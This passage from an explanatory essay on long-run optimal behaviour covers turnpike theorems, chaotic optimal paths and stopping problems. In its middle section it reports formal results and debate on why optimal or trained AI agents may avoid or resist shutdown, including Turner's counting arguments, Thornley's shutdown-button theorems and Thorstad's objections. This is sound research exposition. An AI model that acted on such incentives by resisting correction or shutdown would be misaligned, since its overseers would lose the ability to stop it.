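Faulwasser and colleagues tested the condition on a model of a chemical reactor with two concentrations and a temperature. They replaced the model's exponential terms with polynomials, then used a computer to find a suitable S, a polynomial of degree five. But Trélat and Zuazua consider the condition very strong, and hard or even impossible to check over the whole range of states in practical examples. Many turnpike theorems avoid it by describing only what happens near a given steady state, although an optimal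 path over the whole range may go somewhere else.

### When the best path never comes to rest

Trélat and Zuazua give an example with exactly one best steady state, which optimal paths avoid. A point in a plane circles the origin at a constant speed unless the agent pushes it. The agent incurs a penalty equal to the square of its effort, plus another for the point being in the wrong place. The best steady state is half a unit from the origin. Holding the point there takes a constant effort of 1/2, and the total penalty is 1/2 per unit of time.

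Farther out, there is a circle on which location carries no penalty. The point moves around this circle without any effort from the agent, so circling carries no penalty either. Holding the point still on the circle takes effort. If the radius is 3, the agent can do this at only two places, and the effort there adds a penalty of 9 per unit of time.

Trélat and Zuazua computed two paths of duration 100 for this circle, both starting and ending near the origin. The quantity being minimized came to about 52.4 for the path that stayed near the steady state and about 45.7 for the path that went out to the circle, around it and back. Doubling the duration would add about 50 to the first total and almost nothing to the second. The moving path does better because the agent can visit the best states but can't stay in any one of them without a substantial penalty. The robot in the previous section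 kept picking up and dropping toys for the same reason.

A path like this still has a turnpike, which is now a cycle instead of a steady state. Trélat and Zhang (2018), in *Integral and measure-turnpike properties for infinite-dimensional optimal control systems*, prove a theorem for turnpikes that may be any closed set of states, including a periodic orbit. They make four assumptions:

1. Starting from any state in the set, the agent can achieve the best possible long-run average cost.
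2. The agent can remain in the set forever, and every path that does so achieves that average.
3. The agent can get to the set, and from the set to any required final state, within a fixed time.
4. Time spent away from the set raises the average cost, and more so at greater distances.

Trélat and Zhang prove the theorem by comparing the optimal path with one that goes to the set, stays there as long as possible and then leaves for the required end. The trips to and from the set take a limited time, so their effect on the average vanishes as the problem gets longer. The fraction of time an optimal path spends far from the set therefore shrinks toward zero. This is weaker than the turnpike property defined above, because the total time spent away could still grow. Trélat and Zhang concede that the fourth assumption may be hard to verify, although strict dissipativity implies it.

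Whether a path has come to rest can depend on which part of the state we look at. Trélat and Zuazua describe a model of a 1,500-meter race in which the best strategy is to run at a nearly constant speed except near the start and the finish, so the runner's speed settles while their position keeps changing.

The best path also doesn't have to repeat itself. Trélat and Zuazua construct other problems in which the free region is a ring that contains no closed orbits, only paths that eventually fill almost all of it. An optimal path over a long period spends most of its time in the ring and behaves chaotically. These problems have no discounting, so even a perfectly patient agent may never settle into a regular pattern.

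### Optimal chaos

Economists' models of saving usually exclude such rings by assuming that mixtures are always possible and never harmful. If capital can move from 2 to 8 in one period, and from 8 to 2 in another, then it can also move from the average of the starting points to the average of the end points, which here means staying at 5. Utility is concave, so the mixture is at least as good as the average of the two moves. Resting at 5 is then at least as good, in the long run, as alternating between 2 and 8. (In the world with only the states High and Low in the previous section, there was nothing in between to rest in.)

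This argument fails when the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first move counts twice as much as the second, so the weighted average of the starting points is 4 and that of the end points is 6. The mixture is then a move from 4 to 6 rather than a way of resting, so the agent may prefer to alternate.

An optimal agent may also prefer a much less regular path. *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (Boldrin and Montrucchio, 1986) proves that any twice-differentiable rule that turns today's capital into tomorrow's is optimal for some growth problem with a small enough discount factor, and shows how to construct that problem from the rule.

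One such rule is the logistic map, which takes x to 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. It is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to completely different paths. After eight steps, a start at 0.300 reaches about 0.45, while a start at 0.301 reaches about 0.72. An agent following this rule would act optimally at every step but never settle, and anyone who measured its capital slightly wrong would soon be unable to predict its path.

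In Boldrin and Montrucchio's example, the logistic map requires a discount factor of about 0.01 per step, which seems absurdly low if a step is a year. If a step is a generation of 30 years, the factor is about 0.86 per year, which still implies a very impatient agent.

Later work showed that less impatience is enough. *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization* (Mitra and Sorger, 1999) shows that a rule doesn't have to be smooth to be optimal for some problem, as long as one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some finite factor L. *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (Sorger, 2008) shows that such a problem exists for every discount factor up to 1/L².

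The logistic map stretches distances by at most 4, so it can be optimal at any discount factor up to 1/16, or 0.0625. The tent map takes x to 2x if x is at most 1/2 and to 2 − 2x otherwise. It is also chaotic but stretches distances by only 2, so it can be optimal at discount factors up to 1/4. If each period is a 30-year generation, a discount factor of 1/4 is equivalent to about 0.955 per year, which is no longer implausible.

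Both bounds are exact if the value function, which gives the best total obtainable from each state, is smooth enough. A condition in Sorger's survey implies that the curvature of the value function at a state must be at least γL² times its curvature at the next state, where L is now the factor by which the map stretches distances near the first state. Both maps send the state 0 to itself and stretch distances there by their maximum factor. The two curvatures are therefore equal at 0, so γL² can't be more than 1.

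Patient agents can also have chaotic optimal paths. *Ergodic chaos in optimal growth models with low discount rates*, a paper from the mid-1990s, shows that for every discount factor between 0 and 1 there are infinitely many growth models whose optimal paths are chaotic. The models are strictly concave, so a mixture of two different plans is better than the average of their payoffs. This result appears to conflict with turnpike theorems, which prove that sufficiently patient agents approach a steady state.

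A turnpike theorem for discounted growth keeps the model fixed and makes the agent more patient. Past some threshold, which depends on the model, the chaos or cycling stops. The chaos result shows that for any level of patience, say 0.99, some model has a higher threshold. So, as in finite worlds, knowing that an agent is very patient isn't enough to conclude that it will settle.

Patience limits how chaotic optimal paths can be. Under Sorger's smoothness conditions, the distance between neighboring paths grows in the long run by a factor of at most 1/√γ per step, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1/4, the distance can double at every step, as it does under the tent map. When γ is 0.99, it can grow by only about 0.5% per step, so doubling takes at least 138 steps. But Sorger shows that cycles whose length is a power of 2, such as alternating between two levels of capital, can be optimal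 in some models with discount factors arbitrarily close to 1.

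## Proofs about agents that can be switched off

None of the agents in the previous section had an off switch. To add one to a model, we need to define a state or event after which the agent never acts again, and decide how much the agent values it.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI starts without information about which world it is in, so it assigns a weight to every world that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones. It updates these weights as it observes more and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

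At each step, AIXI assigns a probability to everything it might observe next. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output and no general method can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3 percent probability to never observing anything again. In that case it could never act again either, because its policy needs an observation to respond to.

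The more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state with the same reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if that reward is zero. They add an observation, "dead", to any world with missing probability. It has the missing probability, carries zero reward and repeats forever. The value of a policy is a sum over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The old futures keep their probabilities and the new ones add nothing to the sum, so every policy has the same value in both worlds. An agent with missing probability therefore behaves as if death had a value of zero, although the model doesn't specify a reward for death.

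Martin and colleagues prove a consequence of this for an agent that knows what world it is in and always has some action with a nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 0.3 points per step for as long as it lives. Staying alive is worth 3 and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward the agent can receive while alive lowers the value of staying alive to -7, which makes death the better outcome.

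| Reward per step | Value of staying alive | Value of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 alive, 0 dead | 3 | 0 |
| −0.7 alive, 0 dead | −7 | 0 |
| −0.7 alive, −1 dead | −7 | −10 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change behavior, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, here 10. In the second row, the subtraction doesn't apply to the steps after death, so dying becomes the better choice. In the third row, the designer models death explicitly as a state and subtracts 1 there too, so staying alive is again better by 3.

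Neither theorem covers an action that risks death without making it certain. The agent that earns 0.3 per step would accept a single 1 percent risk of death to earn 0.4 per step afterwards, since 0.99 × 4 is 3.96.

### An agent that grows surer it will survive

AIXI has to estimate how dangerous its world is, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely. They are identical except that one has a 10 percent chance of killing the agent at every step, whatever it does. At first the agent puts its risk of dying in the next step at 5 percent. If it survives 20 steps, the dangerous world looks much less likely, and its estimate falls to about 1.1 percent. After 50 steps the estimate is about 0.05 percent. If the agent is in the dangerous world, the true risk is still 10 percent.

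Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI in general. Each time AIXI survives a real risk, it shifts belief from the true, dangerous world toward a safe version of that world. Its estimate of the risk of dying tends to zero along the path it actually follows. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, since AIXI only sees histories in which it has survived.

AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never observes evidence against its belief that jumping may be fatal.

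As a result, whether an agent protects itself forever can depend on its history alone. Suppose two copies of the agent face the same dangerous world, where a gate keeps the danger out but takes effort to keep shut. One copy has the gate from the start. It is never exposed to the danger, so it never loses its reason to keep the gate shut, and it goes on doing so forever. The other copy gets the gate only after a long run of luck. By then it sees almost no risk, so it leaves the gate open and rests.

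### How many rewards favor shutdown?

Martin and colleagues fix the rewards and ask what the agent does. Turner and colleagues instead ask how common it is for rewards to make shutdown the best choice.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The game can end with the player immediately being killed by a ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple, and the agent cares only about which of these happens. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders.

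We can reach the same conclusion without listing the orders. If an assignment of values makes death best, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so survival is best under at least twice as many assignments as death is.

Turner and colleagues extend this kind of argument to average-optimal agents in finite Markov decision processes. Such an agent chooses among recurrent state distributions, which describe how it could divide its time between states in the long run. Suppose that A and B are two sets of these distributions, that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of B into a member of A, and that the other distributions worth choosing share no states with those in A or B. They prove that, for any initial assignment of rewards to states,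 at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favor ending up in A as favor ending up in B. For example, if a robot has to choose permanently between a corridor with one room and a corridor with three similar rooms, at least as many rearrangements favor the three rooms.

A corollary compares staying in one 1-cycle state with everything else the agent could do in the long run. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle state, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor ending up elsewhere as favor staying in the first. If it can reach a third, strictly more rearrangements favor ending up elsewhere for at least some sets of rewards.

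Under stronger assumptions, we can calculate the exact probability that shutdown is optimal. Suppose the agent can reach N states and stay in any of them, and each state's reward is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. The average-optimal agent settles in the state with the highest reward. By symmetry, each state is equally likely to be that one, so if one of them is shutdown, the probability that it is best is 1/N, or 25 percent for four states and 0.1 percent for a thousand.

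If the agent can also visit states it can't stay in, and N counts only the states where it can stay (the 1-cycle states), then the chance that Off is best is at most 1/N. Messy, Tidy and Off are the three 1-cycle states in the four-state room. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, Off is best about 30 percent of the time instead of 33, because the robot sometimes does better by moving back and forth between Messy and Carrying.

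The figure of 1/N also assumes that the reward for being off is drawn at random like any other. If the designer instead fixes it at zero, as is common in models of death, whether Off is best depends on the range of the other rewards. Off is never best if those rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and always best if they are drawn between −1 and 0. If they are drawn between −1 and 1, and the robot can stay in three other states, Off is best one time in eight.

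### Avoiding shutdown is not acting forever

The corollary shows that average-optimal agents tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle state, but not that they avoid 1-cycle states in general. Suppose a robot could rest in any of a thousand places. Under the assumptions that give 1/N, each place has a 0.1 percent chance of being the best one, so the robot is very unlikely to rest in any one place we name, but it is certain to rest somewhere.

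The corollary also doesn't imply that agents avoid entering such states. Turner and colleagues note that an average-optimal robot may well pass through a resting place where it tends not to stay. But a robot can't leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid being shut down, and it may then stay in the tidy room forever.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, summarizes the result differently. He writes that agents generally avoid 1-cycles, which he describes as states that "can only transition into themselves". That description fits terminal states, whereas an agent may be able to leave a 1-cycle state. A reader who combined Thorstad's summary with Turner and colleagues' definition would conclude that optimal agents avoid settling, but they do settle if they can stay in whichever state they reach.

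The summary is too broad even for terminal states. In the Pac-Man example, most assignments of values lead the player away from the ghost and toward a different terminal state. Thorstad says he left out the corollary to keep the mathematics manageable, and his objections to the theorem don't depend on the summary's wording.

### Whether counting predicts real goals

Thorstad wants to know whether such theorems support the argument that artificial agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He raises three challenges.

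Thorstad calls the first "premise shifting". An agent that resists being switched off doesn't necessarily want to take over the world, though one that did want to would presumably resist. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could want this kind of power to save the whales.

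Power in this sense isn't always worth seeking either. Turner and colleagues build a small world in which one route leads to more power than another, but it is best for only a third of random reward functions.

In the second challenge, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If the agent can stay in any of three states outside Dreamland or 97 inside it, the 1/N argument gives a 97 percent chance that the best state is inside. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we object that a clever agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike, we give up an assumption that the 1/N argument depends on.

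A serious problem for the 1/N figure is that N depends on how finely the modeler divides up the world. A modeler who records only which room the robot is in might find three resting places, while one who records its position to the nearest centimeter would find many thousands. Shutdown would then look far less likely, even though the robot is the same.

Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives these two outcomes, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more rearrangements that favor crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

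Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to choose good rewards, though they think rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Their theorem is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about where an agent's goals came from. People who train an agent know something about this, and how useful the theorem is to them depends on how much they know.

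Turner and Tadepalli try to bring the result closer to real systems by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a decision procedure "retargetable" if changing its settings in certain ways can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death has two distinct variants that lead to fruit, then at least twice as many settings lead to fruit as to death. The settings could be the rewards that engineers use in training, and the procedure could be the whole training process. An agent that always takes the same action, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

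Turner and Tadepalli also note that training rewards may not describe the goals a trained system ends up with. Their version covers many more kinds of agents than the original, but it still counts possible settings, so Thorstad's third challenge applies to it too.

### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the reward functions that an agent might have learned, rather than all reward functions. It assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which is a reward function under which its behavior in training was optimal. Usually many reward functions fit that behavior. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agent's behavior fitted both the goal of getting the coin and that of reaching the end. When the researchers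 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards for the new states had no effect on its behavior in training, so we can swap them freely and still have a goal that fits that behavior.

In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for shutdown is 6, and the agent can stay in another state with a reward of 0.5 per step. Staying is worth 5, so shutdown is better. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 60. With n such states to swap with, each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to n different goals that don't. At least n out of every n + 1 goals therefore favor avoiding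 shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is 9. This is the same count as before, with shutdown as one of N = n + 1 states.

The states used for swapping only need to be ones the agent can keep returning to, so an agent that avoids shutdown might stay in one of them or keep moving in a loop.

The argument works only if rewards are never negative. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 each time it visits any state it can reach, and −1 once for shutting down. Staying on forever then gives a discounted total of −10, so shutdown is better. Swapping rewards between states doesn't change this, because the rewards are all equal. As in Martin and colleagues' theorems, the sign of the rewards matters as much as the number of states.

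Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad finds this implausible. Most people have probably never come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake, but they know from experience with other people's property not to steal it. In his view, trained models also learn general features of situations instead of treating each new state as unrelated to earlier ones. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model could likewise learn that it should honor requests to shut down.

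The proof can still hold if the goals are not all equally likely. Suppose each goal that favors shutdown is ten times as likely as any one of its swapped versions. The probability that shutdown is best would then be at most about 53 percent if n is 9, but only about 1 percent if n is 999. The disagreement is therefore over whether adding states to the world makes avoiding shutdown more probable. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption implies that it does. If agents learn general attitudes, such as respect for requests, the number of states hardly matters. Thorstad allows that ordinary training may include too little experience of shutdown requests to teach the right attitude, which is a question for experiments.

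### When survival widens the options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that makes a finite series of choices, with chance events along the way. Only the final outcome has value, and the model doesn't count states or add up rewards over time. The agent's goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

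The results in this model depend on the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. A dead agent has exactly one, which a living agent could usually produce by doing nothing. The living agent can also produce others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that includes everything another offers and more. If the wider option extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the wider one.

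The argument makes the idealized assumption that an agent can stay alive without doing anything. If survival takes effort, such as fighting off people who want to switch the agent off, staying alive may no longer give the agent everything it could get by being switched off.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict the more likely choice in all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with nine of the outcomes gets a value of 1 from A and 11/12 from B. An agent that wants exactly one of them gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which option is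 more likely to be chosen.

Tarsney thinks the results are most useful for agents that have a good chance of getting near-absolute power, which an agent with almost any goal would want. They may be of little use for agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems are random.

We can also argue for an incentive to survive without treating goals as random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) does so in reply to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who holds that random desires only bias agents toward certain choices. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, shutting it down earlier makes it achieve the goal less well, whatever the goal is. The paper concedes that this shows an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do, because the incentive could be tiny. The argument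 also doesn't apply to a goal that the agent has already achieved and doesn't need to protect.

### The shutdown button

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) also does not use random goals. In its model, an agent knows that somebody may press its shutdown button at the next step. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely by trying to prevent it, or make a press more likely by trying to cause it.

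Suppose the agent values its expected future at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 4 if somebody does. The chance of a press is 10 percent if the agent chooses Prevent, 50 percent if it chooses Leave and 90 percent if it chooses Cause. Prevent is then worth 9.4, Leave 7 and Cause 4.6. If we reverse the two values, Cause is worth 9.4, Leave 7 and Prevent 4.6, so Leave comes second in both cases.

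Thornley's first theorem generalizes this. An agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably choose Cause. The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate expected values. It requires six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
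2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
4. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first in a gamble between them.
5. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
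6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

The theorem does not depend on whether the agent has settled. For example, three robots could be standing in the same tidy room, each receiving no points once it is off. The first earns a point for every step the room is tidy, so it will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. The second earns nothing more now that the room is tidy, so it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. The third loses a tenth of a point for every step it stays on, so it will try to get somebody to press the button.

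Thornley's second theorem shows that the second robot's lack of preference, which may seem safe, is hard to maintain. The theorem adds the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short life or a long one, with zero to five discoveries in either. To be useful, it should prefer more discoveries to fewer in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four to the short life with three. By the same reasoning, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one.

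Tampering with a button usually takes time or resources. Thornley's third theorem shows that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to control the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Suppose somebody is about to switch off the robot that earns a point for every tidy step. The future points it would lose have a discounted value of γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 for a discount factor of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. The robot would accept any smaller loss to stop the button being pressed. In the examples with certain outcomes, more patient agents traveled farther to reach a better resting place, and they will also give up more to defend it.

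Thorstad accepts the proof but argues that it leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so a well-informed agent may come to expect a better future if the button is pressed. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying a request, regardless of the consequences.

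A change in what the agent expects is consistent with all six conditions, and just moves the agent from preferring the unpressed outcome to preferring the pressed one. A dislike of defying requests violates the sixth condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Both require an agent that cares at least somewhat about human welfare or wishes. Thorstad notes that his dog sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him, and he thinks that people who worry about catastrophe need to argue that agents will lack even this much concern for humans.

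Thornley considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button but doubts that this would give real assurance. Manipulation can take many forms, and engineers can't yet predict a system's behavior well enough to be confident that the dislike is broad and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. He is instead exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which could lack a preference between a shorter life and a longer one even when one is slightly improved.

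## Thought experiments with no best moment to stop

Some agents can stop whenever they like but never do, because stopping later always looks at least as good. If such an agent gets its whole reward at the moment it stops, it ends up with nothing. Ramsey's nation, by contrast, could approach bliss forever without reaching it and still do well, because it enjoyed its income along the way.

### Wine that improves forever

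In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever", and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. A mortal owner should drink the wine before dying. But suppose the owner can't die, the bottle can't break and waiting is no trouble. Whatever year she picks, the wine would be better a year later, so she never has a reason to open it. But if she never opens it, she would have done better to drink it on the first day.

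In a numerical version, an agent can stop at any step n and receive a reward of n/(n + 1), or continue. Stopping at step 1 gives 0.5, at step 9 gives 0.9 and at step 99 gives 0.99. Never stopping gives 0. The least upper bound (supremum) of these rewards is 1. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy receives exactly 1. Choosing the step by lottery doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

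Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, credits an equivalent example to Strauch and uses it to show where a standard method fails. The method assigns each state a value, the supremum of what the agent could still get from there, and picks the action with the highest value. Here every state has a value of 1 because the agent can always wait longer. Stopping yields less than 1, and going on leads to another state with a value of 1, so the method always picks going on and the agent gets 0, the worst possible result.

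A simpler rule, "wait if tomorrow is better", fails in the same way when there is no deadline. With a deadline at step 50, an agent following it would wait until step 50 and collect 50/51, the best possible result. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a text on rules that look a fixed number of steps ahead, monotone stopping problems without a deadline must meet extra conditions to guarantee that such a rule is optimal.

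Ross also shows that the standard method can't fail if the agent is minimizing costs that are never negative. Suppose somebody owes a fine of £100 that falls to £50 in the second year, £33 in the third and so on, with no penalty for late payment. The method again leads to waiting forever, which is now the right choice because a person who never pays has a total cost of 0, the lowest possible. Waiting forever also gave a total of 0 in the earlier case, but there it was the worst possible reward.

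A different test works for nonnegative rewards. Ross proves that a policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't earn more from any state by changing its next action and then returning to the policy. Waiting forever fails this test because it earns 0 from every state, and stopping immediately would earn more. The standard method goes wrong because it uses the most the agent could earn from each state rather than the total the policy actually earns.

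### What discounting changes

Now suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9, so that a reward at step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. Stopping at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, and the value keeps falling after that, so the agent stops at step 3. An agent that doesn't discount, but has a 10 percent chance of dropping the bottle at every step, would also stop at step 3.

For a general discount factor γ, waiting from step n to step n + 1 is worthwhile if (n + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so more patient agents wait longer.

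| Discount factor | Best step to stop | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 99 or 100 | 0.980 |

In a finite world, the best policy no longer changes once the agent is patient enough. Here it keeps changing, because although each agent has a best moment to stop, that moment gets later without limit as γ approaches 1.

Discounting also has to outpace the wine's improvement. If the wine got 20 percent better at every step and γ were 0.9, each step of waiting would multiply its discounted value by 1.08, and the agent would again have no best moment to stop.

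### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Dubins and Savage worked out what a strategy needs to be optimal. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated their ideas in standard probability theory and added conditions for nearly optimal strategies.

At any moment, we can add what the agent has collected to the most it can still expect to collect. At the start, this sum is the supremum of its expected total. The sum can't rise on average, and it falls when the agent makes a mistake it can't undo. A strategy is "thrifty" if the sum never falls on average, so the agent never gives up value it could have collected. A strategy is "equalizing" if the uncollected part of the sum shrinks to zero in the long run, so the agent eventually collects what it has kept available.

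Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, state that a plan is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing, and that this holds "in great generality". For nonnegative rewards with a finite supremum, the reason is simple bookkeeping:

supremum − what the strategy earns = value lost through mistakes + value never collected.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if both are zero. An agent that drinks the wine at step 99 loses 0.01 by stopping too early, but it collects all the value that remains. An agent that waits forever makes no single irreversible mistake, since at every step it could still get a value as close to 1 as it liked, but it never collects any of that value. Every strategy for the wine loses value in one of these two ways.

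If rewards have an upper limit and γ is below 1, the discounted value still to be collected shrinks to zero whatever the agent does. Every strategy is then equalizing, so any thrifty strategy is optimal. This is why endless postponement was not a problem in the discounted finite worlds.

Without discounting, theorists often rule out postponement by assumption. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, consider an agent that wants to reach a target before it leaves a safe region, such as an aircraft trying to reach its destination without a collision. A pilot with unlimited fuel could circle the airport safely forever. Circling is thrifty, because the pilot never gives up the chance of landing, but the plane never lands. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a best policy exists if, among other conditions, every policy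 either reaches the target or leaves the safe region in a finite time, which endless circling does not do.

The equalizing condition also limits how an optimal agent can behave in the long run. If an agent adds up nonnegative rewards without discounting, and the most it could collect is finite, then an optimal policy must take it to states where it can expect almost no further reward. The agent can keep moving rather than settle there, but it has almost nothing left to gain.

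### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step.

The agent considers doing nothing. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

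Every moment is equally good for pressing the button, whereas the wine has no best moment to open it. The agent still fails, because delaying the press is thrifty at every step but delaying forever is not equalizing. An agent that only checks whether success is still possible can therefore miss the supremum even when it is easy to attain.

Fallenstein and Soares study agents that can rewrite their own code and that take an action only if they can prove it is at least as good as a default. In the button example, the default is to press. To justify waiting, the agent needs to trust its later self, so we might give it an axiom that whatever its later self proves is true. If the later self uses the same proof system, the axiom implies that whatever this system proves is true. In particular, it implies that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that the system is consistent. The system can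 therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

Without the axiom, an agent using standard set theory can't prove that its later self will press the button, so it presses the button now. But the same lack of trust prevents it from approving obviously harmless changes to its own code. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that agents can avoid the contradiction by trusting their future selves without reason, but then they tend to put off tasks forever.

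One partial solution is to give the agent a series of proof systems, each of which can prove the one below it sound. If the agent starts with the seventh system and its successor uses the sixth, this argument can justify passing the job on at most seven times. That prevents endless delay, but it also limits the agent to seven changes to its code.

A more promising approach uses an infinite series of systems, each of which trusts the next only about claims that would be exposed at some definite time if they were false. "The AI does not destroy the world" is such a claim, because if it is false, it fails on a particular day. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is not, because no matter how long the button has gone unpressed, somebody might still press it. Discounting turns the agent's aim into a claim of the right kind, because if one plan has a lower discounted total than another,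 after enough steps even the highest possible rewards couldn't make up the difference.

Fallenstein and Soares admit that real agents won't reason about the physical world by formal proof, but they expect the problem to extend beyond proofs. They report that a system based on probabilities falls into almost the same paradox. The button problem is easy to fix, since an agent with even a slight preference for pressing earlier would press at once. It is harder to design an agent that can trust its successors in general without postponing forever.

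### Sensible choices that add up to disaster

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can have two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. If he stopped after 20 days in Hell, he would have 40 days in Heaven to come. But God repeats the offer every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell. (If he discounted the future by 1 percent a day, he would do best to stop after those 20 days.)

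Arntzenius and colleagues say that this man's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Two days in Heaven are worth a day in Hell only if he eventually gets to spend them. They then construct a puzzle in which the agent doesn't make this mistake.

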